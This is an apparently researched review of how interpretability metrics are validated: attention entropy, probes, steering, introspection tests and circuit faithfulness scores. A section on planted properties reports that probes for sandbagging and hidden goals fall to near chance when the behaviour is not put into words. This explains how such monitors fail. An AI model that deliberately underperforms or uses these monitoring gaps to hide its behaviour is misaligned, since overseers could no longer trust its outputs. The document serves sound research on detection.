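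Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. This would account for the weaker results on three datasets without a passage, where the best of three layers scored between 0.489 and 0.774.

Answer length could also explain the first-layer entropy results. The benchmark, not the models, supplied a correct answer and a hallucinated one for each question. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that flags any answer of 25 characters or more as hallucinated would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.925, higher than first-layer entropy's for two of the three models.

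It is also reasonable to expect first-layer entropy to pick up such surface features, because first-layer heads act directly on the input tokens, so their weights depend only on which tokens are present and where they are. If the longer answers are sentences ending in a full stop and the short ones end in a name, that alone could change the entropy at the last token. Words shared between the answer and the passage could also affect it, as Aiersilan's explanation requires. Repeating the test on right and wrong answers of equal length would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, 0.941 is weak evidence that attention entropy detects unsupported answers, and it isn't evidence about errors in text that a model writes itself.

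### Attention entropy on answers the model wrote

The strongest evidence for attention entropy comes from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. Their score needs no training. For each head with weights $p_i$, they compute

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. They then average it over all tokens and heads. The formula also measures how easily the weights would move. Raising the score of token $i$ slightly changes its own weight at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$, and adding up these rates over all tokens gives the same expression. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training should have settled the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so spread-out attention should accompany errors. The link between spread and sensitivity is arithmetic, and so can't support the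 metric. The link to errors is a prediction that could have failed.

They tested it on five models and five datasets covering trivia, multi-step questions, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics, and labeled the answers by matching them to a key. Its AUROC averaged 0.736, against 0.646 for output entropy, but varied greatly between models. The table gives each model's average over the datasets and the typical length of the reasoning it wrote before answering.

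| Model | Reasoning tokens, trivia | Reasoning tokens, medicine | AUROC, attention spread | AUROC, output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 310 | 519 | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283 | 505 | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 197 | 368 | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 154 | 501 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | none | 0.536 | 0.723 |

Attention spread distinguished correct from incorrect answers well on the models that reason at length, but was close to chance on the one that doesn't. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the reason as an open question, but response length may be part of it. They stopped every model after 768 tokens and excluded cut-off answers only from the training data. A response cut off before the answer will usually be marked wrong and will be among the longest. Since attention tends to spread out over longer text, the score may partly detect reasoning that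 went on too long. That could still be useful, but counting tokens would be simpler, and the paper reports no such baseline.

*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* has a similar gap. It tested two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key, so the labels are independent of the attention features. Attention features scored higher than output features in all three tests.

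| Model and problems | AUROC, output features | AUROC, attention features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 0.582 | 0.658 |

These scores come from a classifier trained on several attention features, including dispersion across layers, so they don't show how well dispersion works alone. Harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more errors, and the study doesn't control for length. The largest gain was measured on only 254 problems. The researchers split the same problems into training and test sets 50 times. Those splits overlap, so the reported p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ overstates the evidence.

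van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, did check length. The study measured how concentrated each head's attention was, as the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, and trained a probe on the results from all heads. Across three small models, the AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K. For Llama on TriviaQA, neither the length of the prompt nor the length of the answer predicted correctness much better than chance, so length doesn't explain the probe's success there. The labels for TriviaQA came from string matching, which can introduce other errors.

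Attention over the prompt alone, measured before the model answered, gave an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 for attention over the answer. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect which questions are hard for the model, not which answers to a given question are wrong.

The studies also differ on whether wrong answers go with spread-out or concentrated attention. Ostmeier and colleagues found that attention was, on average, more spread out in wrong answers. Van Dijk found that wrong answers more often had moments of extremely concentrated attention. In the dispersion study's classifier, a high maximum attention entropy pointed to failure, while a high average pointed to success. These findings can all be true, since an average can rise while extremes become more common, but they contradict any general rule that focused attention means a reliable answer. A trained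 probe avoids this problem by learning a direction for each head, but the result may not transfer. Van Dijk's probe selected different heads for different datasets, and no head was selected for all four datasets or for all three models.

Ostmeier and colleagues measured how much probes lose on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe on their attention scores averaged 0.867 when trained and tested on the same dataset, about the same as a hidden-state probe at 0.868. On a new dataset, its score fell by 0.131, and it did no better than the untrained average. The hidden-state probe lost more, though they report its score after transfer as 0.739 in one place and 0.62 in another.

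### Which metrics predict errors

The best-supported claim is that a probe trained on labelled answers can predict the same model's errors on the same kind of question. The probe can use either hidden states or per-head attention, with AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. These probes lose accuracy on new datasets, so a team that can't label its own model's answers has much less to rely on.

Among metrics that need no training, agreement between repeated answers has performed most consistently. Semantic entropy never fell below 0.70 in *The Illusion of Progress*. In the vision-language study, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on POPE, where output entropy was at chance. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. This method requires generating every answer several times. Output entropy from a single answer takes almost no extra computation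 and can be worth using, but only after testing it on the intended task, since its score for the same model can be 0.50 on one dataset and 0.75 on another.

The case for untrained attention entropy is weaker. It had no useful relationship with correctness in three vision-language models when researchers averaged the attention heads before computing entropy, and it was close to chance for Llama-3.1-8B on text. Its good results on reasoning models may well be real, but researchers still need to show that they exceed what reasoning length predicts.

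## Validating probes and steering without reading back the same direction

Suppose the team replaces entropy with a probe trained to recognise wrong answers, and the probe does well on new questions. To test whether the model itself uses the information, they steer it along the probe's direction, and the probe's reading rises on all 500 questions. This result was as certain as the rise in entropy, because the team moved the activations in the same direction that the probe measures.

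### The arithmetic of steering

A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, giving a reading of $w \cdot h$ for weights $w$ and activation $h$. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + ad$, where $d$ is the chosen direction and $a$ is the strength. The reading becomes

$$w \cdot (h + ad) = w \cdot h + a(w \cdot d)$$

so it changes by exactly $a(w \cdot d)$, whatever the question was. If the team steers along the probe's own weights, then $d = w$. Since $w \cdot w$ is a sum of squares, any positive $a$ raises the reading. Many probes also add a constant or convert the sum to a probability, but neither step can turn the rise into a fall.

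Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1, 2), and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The table shows the effect of steering with a strength of 3 along three directions, each of length 1.

| Steering direction | New activation | New reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's own, (0.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 4.4) | 5.2 | +3 |
| Partly aligned, (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 4.0 | +1.8 |
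| Perpendicular, (0.8, −0.6) | (3.4, 0.2) | 2.2 | 0 |

The calculation doesn't depend on what the probe learned. The output of a probe with random weights of length 1 would also rise by 3 when steered along the probe's own direction.

Using a second probe doesn't necessarily make the check independent of the steering. Researchers often obtain a steering direction by subtracting the average activation of one set of examples, $\mu_-$, from that of another, $\mu_+$. Any linear probe on the same layer, with weights $w$, that gives the $\mu_+$ set a higher average reading satisfies $w \cdot \mu_+ > w \cdot \mu_-$, so $w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ is positive. Steering along the difference therefore has to raise that probe's reading too, even if someone else trained it with a different method.

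Comparing against random directions doesn't help validate a probe if the outcome is the probe's own reading. Steering changes that reading by the steering strength times the dot product of the steering direction and the probe's direction $w$. When $w$ and a random direction both have length 1 in a space of $n$ dimensions, their dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.018 for 3,000 dimensions. A strength of 3 would raise the reading by 3 along $w$ and typically change it by only about 0.05 along a random direction. This difference follows from the formula, even though it looks like a successful control.

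The result is less certain further along the network. Most language models add each layer's output to its input, so the steering vector carries forward. If the next layer computes $f$, steering changes the reading of a probe with weights $w'$ after that layer by

$$a(w' \cdot d) + w' \cdot [f(h + ad) - f(h)]$$

The first term is the same arithmetic as before. The second depends on what the model learned, and it can strengthen, cancel or reverse the first. In the two-number example, suppose that when the reading exceeds 3, the next layer subtracts 1.5 times the excess. Without steering, the reading is 2.2 and the layer does nothing. With steering along the probe's direction, the reading is 5.2, so the layer subtracts 3.3 and leaves 1.9, which is lower than the 2.2 without steering. A researcher therefore learns about the model from a later reading only to the extent that its change differs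 from $a(w' \cdot d)$, which the researcher can calculate in advance.

### Using an outside judge

One way to avoid this arithmetic is to examine what the steered model writes. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this in *Don't Ask*, a revised version of *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. They built probes for four properties of a chat model (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from answers it wrote under opposing instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They then steered eight small and mid-sized open-weight models and showed the resulting text to a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

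For each of 20 user messages, the model under study wrote one answer while steered towards a property and another while steered away from it. The judge saw both in random order and chose the one that showed more of the property, such as the one that sounded happier. Across three steering strengths, it picked the answer steered towards the property in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and property, with a median of 82%. Its accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and property.

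The judge never saw the activations and could have picked either answer, so no formula guarantees that result. At the lowest strength for focus in Gemma 27B, it chose the intended answer in only 7 of 20 pairs, fewer than the 10 expected by chance. The test is therefore evidence that these directions affect what the models write.

It is much weaker evidence that a direction corresponds to a state such as happiness. The question was which answer *sounds* happier, and a model can write cheerful text for many reasons, such as a user's request for a cheerful birthday card. The probes may well have learned only tone, because the instructions for the sad answers in their training data asked for a melancholic tone, with the sadness showing mostly in phrasing and cadence. Martorell and Bianchi also cite research in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in a text, not only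 the model's own.

The team with the error probe would face the same gap. If they steered towards "wrong" and asked a judge which answer sounded less reliable, the judge might just pick the one that hedged more. Checking the answers against an answer key would show whether they had become wrong.

### What the self-reports measured

Martorell and Bianchi asked whether a model's ratings of its own state, from 0 to 9, match the probes' readings. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the ratings track the model's internal state. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between the rating and the probe's reading of the model's previous response was between 0.40 and 0.76. Replacing the probes with random vectors gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. Steering along each probe also moved the matching rating in the expected direction, which they took as confirmation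 that the ratings depend on the state.

*Don't Ask* uses more models and conversations and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares readings taken during the response before the rating question with readings taken at the token where the model begins its answer to that question. The table gives the average association over eight models, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the reading.

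| Property | Reading before the question | Reading after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The ratings are thus mostly about a state that exists once someone has asked for a rating. Asking about happiness moved the wellbeing reading by an average of 2.8 standard deviations, and asking how long the last response was moved it by about the same amount in the same direction. The later reading unsurprisingly does better, because the model computes the rating from its activations at that same token.

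The two versions use different conversations, probe formulas and statistics, so it isn't clear why the original correlations were so much higher. The revised analysis removes the general drift of ratings and readings over a conversation, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the first version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn, where there is no drift to remove. When the revised study compared conversations at the same turn, the average correlation with the earlier reading was only about 0.1.

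The steering evidence is compatible with both conclusions. Steering the whole conversation, including the question and the start of the answer, moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. Martorell and Bianchi then steered different parts of the text separately in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Steering only the response before the question raised the probe's reading on that response by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating. The rise in the reading was mostly an arithmetic result of the steering, whereas the rating did not have to change with it. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. Focus was a partial exception, since steering everything before the question produced 29% of the full effect on its rating.

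They also steered two Llama models along 20 random directions of the same size as each probe's direction. Unlike the probe's reading, the rating could have changed under any of them.

| Model and rating | Change along the probe (points) | Largest change along a random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, wellbeing | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 3B, interest | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3B, focus | 2.77 | 0.70 |
| 3B, impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 |
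| 1B, wellbeing | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| 1B, interest | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| 1B, focus | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| 1B, impulsivity | 1.28 | 2.81 |

The probe beat every random direction in only half of the cases. For impulsivity in the 1B model, a rise of 1.28 points is weak evidence because an arbitrary push of the same size can move the rating more than twice as far.

### Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

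In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used steering to test whether a model can notice changes in its own activations. Lindsey told Anthropic's models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the injected vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked a model to talk about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

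A model naming the injected concept is weak evidence by itself. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's score for the word "bread" is the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that word. An injected vector that points partly in the same direction as the word's vector raises the score directly, just as steering raises a probe's reading. Lindsey makes a similar point about asking a model what it is thinking about. The model may begin its answer as usual and then say "bread" only because the injection made that word more likely, without having recognised anything beforehand.

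For this reason, the main test requires the model to say that it detects a thought before it names one. A vector for bread has no obvious arithmetic link to the word "yes", but there could be less direct ones. Lindsey tested three:

- The injection might make the model agree with anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes".
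- An urge to mention bread might lead the model to claim a detection, since that gives it an excuse to use the word. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials.
- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors worked only at a much larger size, equal to that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

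Replications in other models have given mixed results on the first of these. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* reports that in open-weight models, injection also raises the score for "yes" on unrelated questions. But in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation, and the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. On questions about the injection, it rose by up to 39.1 points, and random noise of equal size had almost no effect. In several conditions, however, the probability moved more on their hardest control, a set of confusing questions, than on the questions about injection.

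Control questions with obvious answers may be too easy, because steering is less likely to change an answer the model is sure of. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, wrote control questions that closely resembled the real one. At many layers, the steered models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of coherent trials that it could feel the researcher had given it hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the models rarely said "yes" about another model, they said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these controls. Some effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than a comparison with unsteered trials suggests.

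Lederman and Mahowald also found that the correct names probably come from the steering itself. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", but they should have been related to the right answer if Qwen could read the content of an injection even roughly. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer, it named the concept far less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then name whatever word comes most easily, which under continued steering is sometimes the injected one.

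In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect an injection even in that limited sense. If every trial is either normal or injected, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. So they added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They also point out that a simple program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size.

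There is fairly good evidence that some models respond to a disturbance in their activations. The word a model names adds little to that evidence, because the researchers made that word easy for the model to produce.

### Planting a property along with its signal

Researchers have few natural examples of deception or hidden goals for testing a detection method, so they make their own. They instruct or train a model to behave a certain way, then check whether the method detects it. But instructions and training also change other things about the model, and the method may be detecting one of those changes instead.

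*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studies this problem for instructions and written reasoning, testing probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. When the text contains a system prompt or reasoning that reveals the behaviour, a probe can succeed by detecting the content of that text. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

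The filtering result could mean that the probe depended on the revealing words, or that the activations at those words also carried real information about the behaviour, which the filter removed. The study's second test addresses this by training models to behave in the same ways without ever putting the behaviour into words. On these models, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (about chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. A trained model might represent sandbagging differently from an instructed one, so a probe trained on suitable examples may do better. But a monitoring system would need to detect behaviour that models don't put into words.

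Two other studies report similar problems. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. The paper plausibly attributes the drop to reliance on vocabulary, but a probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe rated the harmless request as more malicious in over 90% of harmless-malicious pairs, so the altered requests must still have differed systematically. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The probes mostly responded to the distinctive layout that benchmarks tend to have, whatever the purpose of the prompt.

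The same thing can happen when researchers take the labels from the model's own activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which a model sees labelled examples and then predicts how strongly its activations point in a certain direction. Success was supposed to require access to those activations. But a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the model could have succeeded by using the words alone.

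Training can leave a trace in a model's activations even on text unrelated to what it was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each trained to have one unusual property, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on ordinary web text unrelated to that property and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the trained model's activations made it write about the subject of its training. For example, a model trained on false baking facts answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

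They then gave GPT-5 the results and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the model, it identified the general aim in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it managed 39%, even with 50 chances. Minder and colleagues are cautious about the method's ability to uncover hidden training, because broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. The method's success therefore depended partly on how narrowly researchers had trained the test models.

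They attribute the trace to the training examples all sharing one subject, which let the model reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activations along the trace with those of the original model. The trained model then did worse on its training data, as expected. Two of three models also did better on unrelated text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one part to ten, and with equal parts GPT-5 no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5 on their grading scale. But some models also learned the false facts less well, which may account for part of the improvement.

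Planting a property can thus be a common cause of the behaviour and the method's reading, as temperature was of errors and entropy. Suppose researchers train 20 models to sandbag and leave 20 alone. A detector flags all the sandbagging models and none of the others, for an AUROC of 1. The researchers then train 20 more models just as narrowly on something harmless, such as gardening advice, and the detector flags all of those too. Its AUROC for separating the sandbagging models from the gardening models is 0.5. The detector was detecting narrow training, and the original comparison couldn't have revealed this however many models it included.

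### Controls that can fail

The team with the error probe can still learn something from steering if it measures the result separately. It could steer towards "wrong", grade the new answers against the key, and check whether accuracy fell. It should also steer the other way, because a strong push in almost any direction can damage the model's answers and lower accuracy, but such damage is unlikely to raise it. If the separate measurement has to be another probe, the team can choose one whose weights $w'$ are perpendicular to the steering direction $d$ and read it at a later layer. The direct term $a(w' \cdot d)$ is then zero, and any change comes from the network's own computation.

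Random directions of equal size indicate how much damage to expect, and the number of directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If the probe's effect is larger than that of all 20 random directions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 0.048. (Martorell and Bianchi halve this to 0.024 because they predicted the sign of the effect.) With 99 random directions, the probability before any halving would be 1 in 100.

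A random vector of equal size isn't always a fair comparison. Minder and colleagues warn that it may point in a direction that the rest of the network hardly responds to, which makes almost any meaningful direction look special. As a stronger baseline, they used the difference between a model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, since both activations come from the model's own computation. Concept-injection studies could use these differences alongside random vectors.

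Naturally occurring cases avoid the problems of planting, and naturally occurring errors are plentiful. The team already has a model that gets ordinary questions wrong and an answer key that identifies which ones. It can read the probe without steering the model, and compare the probe with a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. Emotions have no such key, so *Don't Ask* can show that ratings and probes disagree about a model's wellbeing but can't establish which, if either, is right.

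Natural examples of sandbagging or hidden goals are too scarce to validate probes, so researchers will probably have to keep planting them in models. They can at least plant the same behaviour in several ways, then train the probe on models that were instructed to show it and test the probe on models that learned it from varied data. The negative cases should be models trained just as narrowly on harmless subjects. A probe could still pass by detecting something else that all the models with planted behaviour share, but it could no longer pass just by detecting an instruction or the subject of the training data.

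## Checking scores for circuits and explanations that are built from interventions

Researchers use interventions to support metrics based on probes and entropy, but in research on circuits and explanations, the metric is often the effect of the intervention itself. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that perform a task, or the words in a prompt that drove an answer. They then remove or replace some parts or words and compute a score from how the output changes. Nobody has a verified account of how a large model works to check an explanation against, so researchers often score it with the same intervention they used to produce it.

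### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a part of a model that researchers believe performs a particular task. It consists of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the connections between them. One well-studied task is completing sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the name that appears only once.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt (resampling). Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a common formula for how much of the original behaviour a patch recovers:

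$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here g could be the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". Suppose g is 3 on the sentence above and −3 on a corrupted version in which Anna hands over the keys. If copying one head's activation from the first run into the second raises g from −3 to 0, the patch recovers half of the behaviour.

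A faithfulness score tests a whole circuit at once. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the intact model's. A faithful circuit should also repeat the model's mistakes, so the score doesn't measure accuracy.

### Selecting and grading with the same intervention

ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, removes connections whose replacement changes the output little. If researchers then replace all the removed connections in the same way and report that the output barely changed, they are reporting a result that the circuit was selected to produce. Testing on new prompts avoids finding and evaluating the circuit on the same data, but the test still favours the circuit if it uses the same kind of replacement as the search. Replacing the same connections with zeros might give a different result.

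Using the same intervention to build an explanation and to test it can still be legitimate. Asiaee writes each score as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions, which together define the claim. If the claim is that a circuit preserves the model's output when everything else takes values from randomly chosen prompts, making those replacements on new prompts directly tests that claim. The circuit could fail this test, unlike a check that entropy on fixed text rises with temperature, which always passes. A different intervention tests a different claim. For example, Asiaee notes that swapping a tenth of a simplified model's internal values is a much milder test than swapping half of them.

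The score is misleading when researchers take it to show how the model normally performs the task, because the model normally runs with the signals outside the circuit intact. Researchers also have no settled rule for choosing the intervention. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

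In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of equal size gets the higher faithfulness score. Four of their 14 tasks had circuits that earlier researchers had identified in small language models. The other ten used models built to perform a known computation.

Geng and colleagues edited these known circuits to test the score without a search method. They replaced randomly chosen components with the same number from outside the circuit, changing anything from a single component to 75% of the circuit. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A second score, agreement, measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, except in one task,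 where it counted correct answers. They count a pair of circuits as misranked when the one with the lower agreement gets the better faithfulness score.

With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the other ten. The study then compared circuits that four search methods had found in the language models. Among these methods, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

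| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of agreement in misranked pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

Geng and colleagues call this an objective-level recovery gap. A better search won't help if it finds the better circuit but that circuit's score rules it out.

The losses in the table are small. With 100 test prompts, a difference of one or two points is one or two prompts, so in many of these pairs neither circuit may really be better. Some edited circuits give stronger evidence, since 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the language-model tasks with resampling involved a loss of at least five points. Replacing signals with zeros produced many more misrankings, with a median loss of 14 points, but the agreement score still used resampling, so the two scores were then testing different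 claims.

Even with the same intervention, the scores can disagree without the faithfulness score being wrong. Suppose the intact model gives the correct name a probability of 0.95 on each of ten prompts, and one other name gets the rest. Circuit A gives the correct name 0.55 on every prompt. Circuit B gives it 0.95 on nine prompts and 0.45 on the tenth. A's top answer matches the model's on all ten prompts and B's on nine, but the average KL divergence is 0.41 for A and 0.06 for B. Geng and colleagues would count a preference for B as a misranking, though B seems the better account of this model.

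### Restoring the signals outside the circuit

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive replaced signals from outside it, so the circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how well it works with the replacements.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs that had a loss of at least half a point and stayed misranked on new prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to the values the intact model had computed for the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection gave the better faithfulness score to the circuit with higher agreement on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

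This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is right, because 50 attempts give a ranking many chances to flip. Restoring every signal would make both circuits reproduce the intact model exactly, so large restorations also shrink the difference the score is meant to detect. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration can reverse a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also caution that the restored signals may contain information the circuit wouldn't compute by itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score.

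### The level of detail

A circuit can also get a high score because the test keeps more of the model than the circuit contains. Suppose a search selects one connection from each of 20 attention heads, and each head has 50 outgoing connections. Edge-level grading keeps only the 20 selected connections. Source-level grading keeps all 1,000 connections that leave those heads, including the 980 that the search rejected.

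In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that source-level grading raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over edge-level grading. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five small Pythia models on a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from prompts made of common tokens and others from prompts made of rare ones.

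Edge-level tests suggested that the models handled common and rare tokens by a shared mechanism, even though the circuits contained different connections. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Source-level grading hid the shared mechanism because the extra connections made the circuits look more complete than they were.

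Edge-level grading suits claims about specific connections, but testing a claim about whole components requires keeping all their outputs. The known circuits in Geng and colleagues' ten constructed models were lists of components, and keeping only the connections drawn between them would have dropped part of the computation. One circuit with 30 such connections needed 587 to reproduce its original behaviour.

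### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers often suspect that a model stores a piece of information along one direction in its activations rather than in a whole component. They can patch just that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

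Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so the information travels through the third. An input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit. Instead, the difference between the runs in the first unit, which the output ignores, caused the patch to raise the second unit from 0 to 2.

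They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Patching the learned direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that most of the effect came from a dormant pathway.

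In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also read the feed-forward result as a failure to find anything, because patching that direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components, each shifting the preference by half, could together change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of examples, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that it may have overfitted.

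The reply's main technical argument is less convincing. Wu and colleagues test the third hidden unit, which both sides accept as genuine, by removing its unread part. Only a fifth of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires. They say rescaling would strengthen their point, but it restores the full output of 5. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output reads only one direction. So the toy network can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

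### How training inflates a patch's effect

The argument has since moved from one possible illusion to a general property of learned patches. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. If d is a direction of length 1, Δ the difference between the two runs' activations, and w the gradient of the output, then the effect of patching along d is approximately

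$$(d \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot w)$$

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $\Delta \cdot w$, the approximate effect of patching the whole activation. The effect along one direction can be larger than this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), so patching the whole difference has an effect of 1. Patching along Δ's direction also gives 1. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), gives 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction gives −0.21. Training that rewards a larger effect will select the halfway direction, even though it represents the difference between the runs less cleanly than Δ's direction does.

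The usual DAS objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the activation just before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state. For one model judging film reviews, the effect was about three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the input.

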